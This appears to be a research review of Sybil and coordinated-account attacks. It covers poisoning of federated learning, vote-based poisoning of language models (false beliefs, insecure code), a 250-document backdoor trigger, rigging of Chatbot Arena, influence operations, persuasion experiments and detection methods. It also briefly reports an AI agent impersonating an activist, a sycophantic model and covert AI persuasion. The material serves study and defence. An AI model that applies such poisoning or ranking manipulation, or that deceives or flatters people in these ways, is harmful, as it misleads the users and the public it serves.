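*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that most research had greatly exaggerated the danger to federated systems in commercial use. Earlier papers often assumed that an attacker controlled between 20% and 50% of the clients. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control about 250 million phones to reach 25%. The researchers, two of whom worked at Google, thought that an attacker might realistically corrupt the data on 0.1% of devices. They put the limit at 0.01% for attackers who send arbitrary updates, because that requires breaking into the device.

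Large systems also train on only a small sample of clients in each round. If a server picks 50 at random and 0.01% of all clients are hostile, a hostile client takes part in about one round in 200. Honest clients can undo much of the damage in the rounds between attacks.

The table gives the accuracy of models trained with a plain mean, with Shejwalkar and colleagues' own improved attacks among those tested.

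| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data from 0.1% of clients | Arbitrary updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with a plain mean. Their results for poisoned data support this conclusion. The last column is harder to reconcile with it, since one client in 10,000 lowered the accuracy of two models by nine or ten percentage points. The researchers describe a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service and difficult for its owner to notice. Simple defences removed most of the effect, but they noted that real applications had adopted only the plain mean.

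Their estimates apply to real devices that an attacker has taken over. They assumed that a commercial system already keeps out Sybil accounts, and said that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. This advice is sensible, but it does not address what happens to a company that has not fixed the problem.

The replies focused on this assumption. Farhadkhani and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can achieve the same result with data doesn't need to break into anyone's phone, and that web platforms make it easy to create accounts and invent activity. They cited Facebook's removal of about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 as evidence of the scale of the problem. But that figure counts accounts Facebook caught, so it is weak evidence of how many stayed active long enough to train a model.

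Cao and Gong replied that the 0.01% limit does not apply to fake clients, because adding them is much cheaper than taking over real ones. They also objected to judging security by average results, because a hostile client that takes part near the end of training can do damage that later rounds have no time to repair. However, their own experiments had only 1,000 real clients, and on a system the size of Gboard, adding fake clients equal to 1% of the real ones would take 10 million fake phones.

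*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) narrowed the disagreement, which had started with an earlier paper that Houmansadr also worked on. The three accepted that nobody could add fake clients to Gboard or Siri on a large scale, because those services are strongly protected against them. But they considered fake clients a realistic threat to applications with weaker protection, and to models trained on the users of a social network such as Facebook or Twitter, where fake accounts are common.

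They also compared the harm done by fake and compromised clients, in a test on photographs in ten categories with a server that took the median of the updates instead of the mean. When 20% of clients were compromised, accuracy fell to 10.6%, about the same as guessing. The same share of fake clients, which had no real data to imitate, lowered it only to 32.8%.

Much of that difference disappeared when the attacker had a small amount of real data. The researchers used an image generator to produce more data like that of five compromised clients and gave the results to 244 fake clients, and accuracy fell to 11.5%. With data from one compromised client, it fell to 13.3%. An Operator's fake clients can therefore do nearly as much harm as real devices if they have a few real users' data to copy, at least on a task this simple.

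## Can a few users steer a language model that learns from feedback?

In experiments on small language models, 200 votes on a model's own replies changed which of two statements it picked as true. The votes had much less effect on its answers to open-ended questions, except when the task was to write code. How far a few users could change a commercial chatbot is unknown, because companies disclose little about which votes they train on or how they filter them.

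### From a thumbs up to a new probability

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Tuning on feedback makes replies like the upvoted ones more probable and replies like the downvoted ones less probable.

Users can give feedback by rating a single reply thumbs up or down, or by choosing which of two replies they prefer. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) tunes a language model on single rated replies, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) tunes it on pairs. Another approach first trains a separate "reward model" to predict people's preferences, then uses its scores to tune the language model.

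KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

ratio = probability of the reply now ÷ its probability in the original model

Leaving out a baseline and a scaling constant, the losses are

loss for an upvoted reply = 1 ÷ (1 + ratio)

loss for a downvoted reply = ratio ÷ (1 + ratio)

Suppose users ask about an invented animal, and 5% of the time the model replies that the animal exists. The loss for that reply depends on the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. The ratio starts at 1, which gives a loss of 0.5. If training on upvotes makes the reply four times as probable, the loss falls to 0.2, and one in five people who ask will get the false answer.

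Unlike the fake clients in federated learning, a voter can only reward replies that the model produces. If a reply has probability *p*, the user gets to upvote it in a share *p* of attempts. The upvote then has less room to work the closer *p* already is to 1. In a simple model where the push is proportional to that room,

average push per attempt = *p* × (1 − *p*)

This is about 0.05 for a reply with a probability of 5%, 0.25 for one with a probability of 50%, and zero for a reply the model always or never gives. Votes therefore have the most effect on replies with a probability near 50%.

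A few users have more effect on subjects that few other people vote on. If 10,000 users rate replies about recipes, essays and spreadsheets, their votes change the model, but hardly any of those changes make it less likely to present an invented animal as real. On a common subject, such as the capital of France, many ordinary votes would reward the correct answer.

### Two hundred votes for an invented animal

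*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who can only write requests and vote on the replies. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers two freely available models with about 7 billion parameters each, Zephyr-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B. The main results are for Zephyr.

The user prompted the model so that it sometimes gave a true statement and sometimes a false one, then upvoted the false statements and downvoted the true ones. The researchers simulated this by mixing 200 such votes with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset and tuning the model with KTO. They then asked the tuned model questions as any other user might, without the wording that had produced the false statements.

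| What the votes promoted | Choice between two answers | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | False answer rose from 5% to 65% | Model returned to its original answers |
| Fake financial news | False answer rose from 34% to 81% | Model returned to its original answers |
| Insecure code | Insecure answer rose to 53% | Insecure code in 60% of replies |

Random guessing would give 50% in the first column of results, so 65% is a large change but indicates a fairly weak belief. The code result is more worrying because it also appeared when the model wrote freely. The insecure code skipped a check that protects a connection to a website but otherwise worked. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily make a model favour something it already knows how to do than accept a new fact.

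The model gave false answers to open questions only 16% of the time, even when 5,000 of the 10,000 votes came from the attacker. A poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives lower figures for large amounts of data, 11% for invented facts and 8% for fake news. A small group could not supply half the feedback on a popular chatbot, but it might supply half of that on an obscure subject.

Being able to write the replies made a much bigger difference. When the researchers put the false answers about the invented animal directly into 10% of 2,000 training examples, the model gave those answers in 93% of its replies to open questions.

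The number of hostile votes seemed to matter more than their share. With 100 votes for fake news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think the ordinary votes pushed the model in unrelated directions and so did little to cancel the hostile ones. But one of their false stories was about a fall in the US stock market, a subject many people ask real chatbots about. Those people's votes might counteract the hostile ones more than votes from a general-purpose dataset did.

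The tuning method mattered too. With DPO, the researchers report only 11% for the choice between two answers and 5% for open questions. These results are much weaker than those with KTO, though the researchers call them comparable. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed in most experiments, so a company that checked only for general ability would probably have missed the false beliefs.

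One person could cast 200 votes from a single account. If a company counted only one vote per account on any subject, the same campaign would need 200 accounts. Most of the networks investigators have documented had more accounts than that.

### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

Users can also affect a model before anyone votes on its replies, because companies first train language models on large amounts of public text. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models to test how many harmful documents it takes to implant a backdoor at that stage. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase.

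The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. At every size, 250 harmful documents implanted the backdoor, but 100 did not. Those 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a more than twentyfold drop that did not weaken the effect. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the gibberish began after about the same number of harmful documents.

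This is probably because ordinary text contains almost nothing about what should follow such a phrase, so adding more of it doesn't counteract the attack. Spreading a belief or promoting a product is harder, because the message has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, often on subjects where thousands of other documents contradict it. Anthropic noted that earlier research had found more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, harder to implant than gibberish. It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or whether a backdoor would survive later tuning. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considered a bigger obstacle than writing them.

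An earlier experiment more closely resembled advertising. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) altered 3% of the pairs in a public preference dataset. In the altered pairs, the user's message ended with a common short sentence, and the preferred reply mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. The researchers then tuned 21 models on the data, mainly with DPO.

The effect varied widely by model and subject. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, the sentence raised the share of replies that mentioned Starbucks by 95 percentage points, but the share that mentioned Tesla by only 4. Yi-1.5-9B hardly changed for any of the four subjects. The effect did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. The average fell from 67 points to 12 between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but rose from 37 points to 82 between the 4-billion and 14-billion versions of Qwen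 1.5.

The attacker could rewrite the replies, as in the strongest *LLM Hypnosis* test, but an ordinary voter can't. Fu and colleagues found that the effect depended on the share of altered pairs. In a dataset of fixed size, the number of altered pairs rises with their share, so this result doesn't contradict the finding about 250 documents.

### Rigging the rankings of models

Votes also decide public rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, a user enters a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons:

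probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their matchups, and one that leads by 10 points should win 51.4%. Neighbouring models can be only a few points apart, so a small change in the votes can swap their places.

A high rank can bring a company customers, publicity and investment. Gamblers also have a motive, because a prediction market on which company would lead the ranking on 31 January 2026 had a volume of about $1 million, according to Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of January*.

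Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but this protection is weak. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can tell whether a reply came from a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy, using little more than its words. The paper's simulated attacker voted only when the favoured model appeared. The simulated attacker in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) voted on every pair. Voting on the other pairs works because the scores are linked, so a defeat for a close rival can help the favoured model even when the favoured model isn't in the comparison.

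Two later papers worked with smaller sets of votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) calculated which votes most influenced the result. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of raising a model's rank.

| Researchers | Votes in the data | Change in the ranking | Votes needed |
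|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | Second place to first | 696, from about 45,000 comparisons |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | Fifth place to first | 3,127, from about 206,000 comparisons |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | Up about 10 places | 20,000 |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 57,477 | A new model in first place | 9 added or 3 reversed |
| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 | Up 2 or 3 places | Under 2,000 |

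The nine votes in the table are a worst case. Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose the most influential pairs using all the data, whereas Arena gives its users random pairs. In three of their other datasets on AI models, adding as many as 5% more votes did not change the leader. When they required the new order to be statistically clear, the number of changes needed rose 13-fold on average. Still, even rankings built from honest votes can depend on very few of them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes could be enough to change the top places.

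Rigging votes is laborious when models are paired at random. The attacker in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' study had to go through about 65 comparisons for each useful vote. Voting on every pair wastes less effort. With 20,000 votes, this method raised models by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only when the favoured model appeared. Min and colleagues mention "hundreds" of votes in their summary, but they used 20,000 in most of their experiments.

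Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed to move a ranking rose roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, unlike in the backdoor experiment. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, and 2% of that would be more than 100,000. Thousands of honest votes on a well-known model dilute the fake ones, while almost no honest feedback involves a trigger phrase. Specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, are easier to move because they have only about 100,000 votes.

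An operator could even raise a model's rank while voting honestly, by choosing which questions to ask. Fleisig and colleagues raised one model from 33rd to 18th place by adding comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. Someone who can submit models can also influence the ranking by adding models instead of voters. Adding ten copies of a suitable competitor raised some models by as many as 15 places, because the favoured model beat the copies more reliably than its rivals did.

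When Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported the problem to Arena in August 2024, the site already used bot detection, limited how fast people could vote, looked for malicious users and discarded votes on replies that revealed a model's name. By January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, and it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. The researchers had estimated that an attack on a site with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the program that recognises models.

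The proposed checks on voting patterns helped only partly. One caught attackers who voted at random whenever the model they were promoting was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went against a strong favourite, but the attacker's model still rose more than six places. Fleisig and colleagues gave less weight to wins by low-ranked models. With this change, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

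### What is known about models in use

None of these researchers cast rigged votes in a live ranking, but Min and colleagues tested whether their program could recognise replies that came through Arena itself. It identified at least 22 of 30 replies from each of three models. This shows that Arena's anonymity was weak in practice, but it doesn't show how many fake votes would have passed Arena's other checks.

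Even less is known about chatbots. Hillel and colleagues say that companies periodically update their models with users' feedback, and cite OpenAI's 2025 account of how GPT-4o became sycophantic, or too eager to please. They also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the attacker's statement in 43% of 150 samples, so a user could get a leading commercial model to write false statements to vote on. The researchers could not tune GPT-5 on those votes, so the result doesn't show that voting would have changed the model.

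The outcome would depend on how many votes OpenAI keeps, whether it limits each account's influence, and whether anyone checks upvoted replies before training. A reviewer could easily reject a reply about an animal that does not exist, but would be much more likely to overlook a missing security check in code that works.

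## Do these networks change what people see, say or believe?

Networks of fake accounts often inflate views and likes, but many recently documented networks reached few real people. Covert campaigns can change what people talk about, though the best measurement of this comes from a campaign that relied on paid influencers. There is little evidence that such campaigns change many people's beliefs or votes.

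### Counts, exposure, conversation and belief

An Operator can inflate a post's counts, get real people to see it, get them to discuss its subject, or change what they believe or do. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. Spamouflage Dragon, a network that supported the Chinese government, ran hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) reports that all the reactions to the network's posts came from its own accounts. Real people who see a post may scroll past it, and those who discuss it may only be making fun of it.

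Some operators only need to raise a count, whether or not it affects what people see, say or believe. Michael Smith earned royalties from fake streams that no human listened to, and a firm that sells views has delivered its product once the view count goes up.

Counts are the easiest outcome for outsiders to see, so people can give them too much weight. According to press reports, posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, may have reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook between 2015 and 2017. Nimmo objected that the figure left out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, did not account for fake amplification and did not show how often each person had seen the posts.

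Even street protests can be hard to interpret. In May 2016, the same company organised two opposing rallies in Houston, Texas, and encouraged one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first thought the operation had succeeded but later doubted it, because outsiders did not know what the company wanted to happen.

### The Breakout Scale

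Nimmo's Breakout Scale tracks whether a campaign's content spreads beyond the community where the Operator planted it, which Nimmo calls a breakout. This avoids having to measure belief. Anthropic used the scale to rate eight of the nine influence operations in its 2026 report. It did not rate the ninth, in which people used Claude to prepare stories for Russian state media.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Anthropic's cases |
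|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenya |
| Two | New communities on one platform, or several platforms without a breakout | French agency, Malaysia, People's Mojahedin |
| Three | New communities on several platforms | Bangladesh, United Arab Emirates, Iranian state institutions |
| Four | Mainstream media | Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | None |
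| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

The categories describe potential influence. A politician might repeat a false story and convince nobody. The Houston rallies count as Category Six because of the call to bring guns, although very little happened.

Some of Anthropic's ratings look too high. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. That fits Nimmo's definition of Category Two. The Category Four rating for the Central African Republic rests partly on daily broadcasts by a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had founded and funded. A station broadcasting its own backer's material is not a breakout, though local news outlets also carried the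 content.

Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. The French agency's articles drew almost no visible response from real readers. The operations with the widest genuine audiences used state media, such as radio and television, and did not need fake accounts to reach them. Even then, one Telegram post that Anthropic traced to Claude had only about 2,000 views.

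Low reach doesn't prove that a network was harmless. Anthropic stopped several operations, including the French one, before they could build an audience, so nobody knows how far they would have spread.

An operation may also do harm without a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works poorly for campaigns that try to build relationships or join communities. In the operation Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an AI agent studied about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then impersonated him in live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise. A Category Two rating describes how widely that operation spread, but not how it could affect the people in those conversations.

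### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy

Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that invented the story about Cartier jewellery, had a much clearer effect on public discussion. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) examines 11 stories the campaign released between July 2023 and December 2024 about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife, Olena Zelenska. Other stories in the series were about yachts, a French vineyard and a Bugatti sports car.

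The researchers took advantage of the stories' unusual vocabulary. Hardly anyone mentioned Zelenskyy and Bugatti together before the campaign invented the purchase, and it is difficult to discuss the story without naming the car. For each story, they calculated

story's share = posts that mention Zelenskyy and the story's keywords ÷ all posts that mention Zelenskyy

They did this for posts on X in the week starting with the story's release and in the four weeks before and after it, and made a similar calculation for Google searches. To find out whether the stories increased talk of corruption or merely replaced other accusations, they had an OpenAI model classify 40,000 randomly chosen posts about the couple.

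The table gives the average share before a release and the change afterwards, in percentage points.

| Measure | Before release | First week | Second week | Third week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts containing the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | +7.6 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| Posts accusing the couple of corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Searches containing the story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

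On average, about 8% of the first week's posts about Zelenskyy concerned the new story. Posts that mentioned the couple averaged about 75,000 a day, so the story would account for roughly 40,000 of them in a typical week. The effect faded quickly, and the rise of 1.6 points in the third week varied so much between stories that it could be due to chance.

Talk of corruption returned to its usual level within a week, but the campaign kept releasing new stories. An extra 6.8 points in each of eleven weeks raises the average over the 78-week period by about one point, roughly a tenth of the usual level.

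The sudden interest in Zelenskyy and Bugattis is hard to explain without the campaign. The corruption figures are less certain, because such accusations sometimes rose when there was no new story, and the model missed about 42% of the accusations that human readers identified. The method also counts posts instead of people, so a few very active accounts could strongly affect the result. The study could include only stories that somebody had traced to the campaign, and those may be the ones that spread best.

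The keyword counts include posts that questioned a story as well as those that repeated it. But only 0.3% of posts in the sample rebutted corruption claims, while 10.3% supported them, even though fact-checkers debunked nearly every story, often quickly.

Sybil accounts played a secondary role in spreading these stories. Viginum, a French government unit, examined 77 Storm-1516 stories and found that sometimes a single fake account posted a story first and paid influencers with large followings then spread it. It did not find widespread use of bot networks. In 2024, a pro-Trump influencer told CNN that a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud.

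Warren and colleagues repeated their analysis without the fifth of users with the fewest followers, a rough way to exclude bots, and found similar or larger effects. Their study therefore shows what a covert campaign can achieve through people who already have an audience. Accounts with no followers would first have to get a recommender to show their posts to anyone.

### From talking about a story to believing it

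Warren and colleagues did not measure whether people believed the stories. Earlier studies by Bail and colleagues in 2020 and Eady and colleagues in 2023 found no changes in the political attitudes or behaviour of American Twitter users who had encountered Internet Research Agency accounts.

Warren and colleagues object that these comparisons could miss indirect effects. Suppose a false story lowers support for Ukraine by two points among people who saw the original post, and by the same amount among people who heard it from a friend. Comparing the two groups would show no effect. The criticism is fair, but it only means that an indirect effect could exist.

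Experiments can test persuasion more directly by choosing at random who receives an argument. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive in conversation than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

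People in such experiments discuss a subject because researchers ask them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during everyday use, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states joined the experiment after using it for four weeks.

For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against each user's view.

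The covert arguments moved opinion on a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions detected a small effect from the covert arguments, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

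One reason for the difference is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. Even then, 40% of the group never saw the argument.

But the people who did see it also changed their views very little. On the combined measure, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for them, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.) People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also brief, with sentences that named basic income totaling 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

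Timing may explain part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but some people in the covert group had probably last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, still well below 0.36. This comparison is less reliable because people's own behaviour determined who was in this subgroup.

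The experiment tests persuasion, not amplification. Each person talked privately with one chatbot and saw no like counts, other commenters or trending lists, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when a Sybil network makes a view look popular. The shortage of openings to bring up a subject may not apply to social media, where a recommender can show people posts about subjects they never raised. Short arguments are probably weak there too, because a fake comment is more like a passing mention than a long conversation.

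### Is most of the effort wasted?

One reason to doubt that these networks change what people believe is the lack of visible results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that highly persuasive AI is now available to every political campaign and intelligence agency, yet there is no evidence of it persuading people outside studies. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) suggests that turning persuasive ability into real-world influence may be harder than it seems. Velez and colleagues add that people who pay the most attention to politics tend to have the views that are hardest to change.

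The number of networks is not good evidence that they work. According to former employees, the Internet Research Agency closely tracked how many posts its staff wrote and how many likes and retweets the posts received. An Operator can satisfy an employer or client with such figures even if no voter changes their mind. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether they affect public opinion.

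Linvill and Warren think that looking only for changed minds misses much of what campaigns try to do. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing their minds, because policymakers may mistake the conversation for public opinion. The PNAS article by Warren and colleagues cites research on Twitter in which legislators followed the public's choice of subjects more often than they led it, and responded especially to their own supporters. If so, a false picture of what supporters care about could affect policy without changing any voter's beliefs.

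Journalists can also mistake fake accounts for real people. In January 2017, the *Los Angeles Times* included tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts posing as Americans in an article about reactions to Starbucks's plan to hire refugees. A few months later, after a terrorist attack in London, some of Britain's biggest tabloids reported an anti-Muslim tweet from another Internet Research Agency account. Much of the coverage was hostile, but it introduced the account to a far larger audience.

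Politicians have repeated false stories too. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, shared a link to the Storm-1516 story about yachts and used it to argue against funding Ukraine. That would be Category Five on the Breakout Scale. But Greene had already opposed such funding, so the story may have given her an argument without changing a vote. This route to influence is plausible and has some clear examples, but nobody has measured how often it changes a decision.

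Overestimating fake accounts can also mislead people about public opinion. In October 2026, for example, a rumour spread on X that strikes on Yandex had silenced Russian-run accounts among supporters of Donald Trump, the British party Reform UK and the German far-right party AfD. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views. According to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, the chart that people cited most often mainly measured traffic from Yandex's web-indexing software. It contained no data on social media accounts.

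Graphika, a company that maps online communities, counted 40,365 posts from AfD-related accounts on Sunday 11 October, after the strikes began, about 4% fewer than the 42,040 it counted a week earlier. In the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. Anyone who believed the viral posts might have concluded that much of these parties' online support was fake.

### Romania's annulled election

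Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. On 4 December, the sitting president released intelligence documents that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, as well as payments to people who promoted Georgescu. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

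The court cited undeclared campaign funding and the use of digital technology to manipulate voters, among other breaches. It did not estimate how many votes the accounts changed. The annulment was a policy response, so the campaign would belong in Category Six of the Breakout Scale even if the fake accounts had won Georgescu no votes.

Georgescu received about 2.1 million votes. To work out how many depended on fake engagement, an investigator would need to know how many people saw his videos because of it and how they would otherwise have voted. TikTok might be able to estimate the number of viewers from its records. How they would have voted is much harder to determine, because ballots are secret and real supporters, paid influencers and fake accounts were all promoting the same candidate. His unexpected success doesn't show that fake engagement won him votes, since polls can miss a late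 change in opinion whatever its cause.

Even a small effect could have mattered, because fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, and only the top two candidates advanced to the runoff. But it is difficult to show that an effect of that size occurred. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

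The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, held in May 2025. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won 41% of the first-round vote with Georgescu's support, then lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan. Simion's result suggests that many Romanians wanted a candidate of this kind, but it can't show how they would have voted in 2024 without the TikTok campaign, because the annulment may have won Simion votes.

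## How are coordinated accounts detected?

Detectors look for traces that accounts under one controller share but independent people rarely do, such as links, timing, wording or software. Each method can catch only networks that leave the trace it looks for. Because fake accounts are usually a small minority, even an accurate detector can flag more real people than fakes.

Sybil accounts have to push a recommender in the same direction for their effects to add up, but acting alike leaves evidence of coordination. That evidence isn't always clear, because real people often act alike too, and because the accounts only need to match in what they promote.

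### Links between accounts

Some early detectors, including SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and SumUp, used the friendship links between accounts. Their designers assumed that an Operator could link any number of Sybils to each other, but that few real users would accept a friend request from a stranger. The Sybils would then form a tight cluster with few links to everyone else. Most of these programs searched for such clusters with random walks, which move at random from friend to friend. A walk that starts from a real user seldom crosses one of the few links into the cluster.

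Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, tested the assumption that Sybils link mostly to each other. They studied Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. The company gave them data on 667,723 Sybil accounts it had banned. Most had no link to any other Sybil (over 70% according to the paper's introduction, 80% according to its results section). The rest formed clusters, but contrary to the assumption, every cluster had more links to real users than between Sybils. The largest had 63,541 Sybils, with about 135,000 links to each other and 9.8 million to real users.

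Most links between Sybils were accidental. They formed at random points in the accounts' lives, whereas an operator who wanted a cluster would probably have created those links first. The software that managed the accounts sent friend requests to popular users. Some Sybils had become popular, and Sybils accepted almost every request, so they occasionally befriended one another. Real users accepted only 26% of the Sybils' requests, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users, but this was enough to spread the Sybils throughout the network.

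Sybil accounts on the social network Renren could be detected by how they made friends. Yang and colleagues compared 1,000 Sybils with 1,000 real users and found that the Sybils sent friend requests faster, had more of them refused, and befriended people who did not know each other. A simple rule based on these three differences caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. Renren had already caught these Sybils by other means, so the test could not show whether the rule would find new ones. It evidently did, since Renren used a version of it to ban about 100,000 more accounts in six months.

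### Why accurate detectors flag so many real people

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts and 1% of them are fake. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real users.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,000,000 | 950,000 |
| Real | 99,000,000 | 990,000 |

More than half of the flagged accounts belong to real people. In a test with equal numbers of fake and real accounts, 99% of the accounts flagged by the same detector would be fake. Renren's rule had lower error rates, but on this platform it would still flag 495,000 real users along with 987,000 fake accounts.

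To catch 95% of the fakes while keeping real people to 1% of the flagged accounts, the platform's detector could wrongly flag no more than about one real user in 10,000. False alarms do less harm if a flag leads to a further check instead of a ban, but that approach requires nearly two million checks.

### Shared timing and content

Many current methods link two accounts if they do the same thing at about the same time, such as posting the same web address within a minute, and then look for densely linked groups. Analysts first used these links to study campaigns that a platform had already removed. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) tested whether the links could also reveal unknown campaigns. It compared activity in ten campaigns that Twitter had tied to governments with activity among members of the US Congress,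 members of the UK Parliament, academics and randomly chosen users.

When one classifier was trained on a campaign's earlier activity, it achieved an F1 score of 0.98. On campaigns absent from its training data, the best score was 0.71. It caught 88% of the campaign activity, but only 60% of what it flagged came from a campaign. That share fell to 28% when campaigns made up 10% of the groups instead of 25%, although the classifier also had fewer campaigns to learn from. Tactics differed between campaigns and sometimes changed within one. For instance, a Saudi campaign posted identical tweets for most of 2018 and then switched to sharing the same links and hashtags.

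AI can now reword every post so that the text from coordinated accounts no longer matches. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tests detection under this condition. It uses 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran, and adds AI-written campaigns about fictional events, each run through 5 to 20 fake channels. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake channel as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

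| Evidence | When the campaign left this trace | When it did not, or left little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared web links | 1.00 | No better than guessing |
| Posts within minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 |

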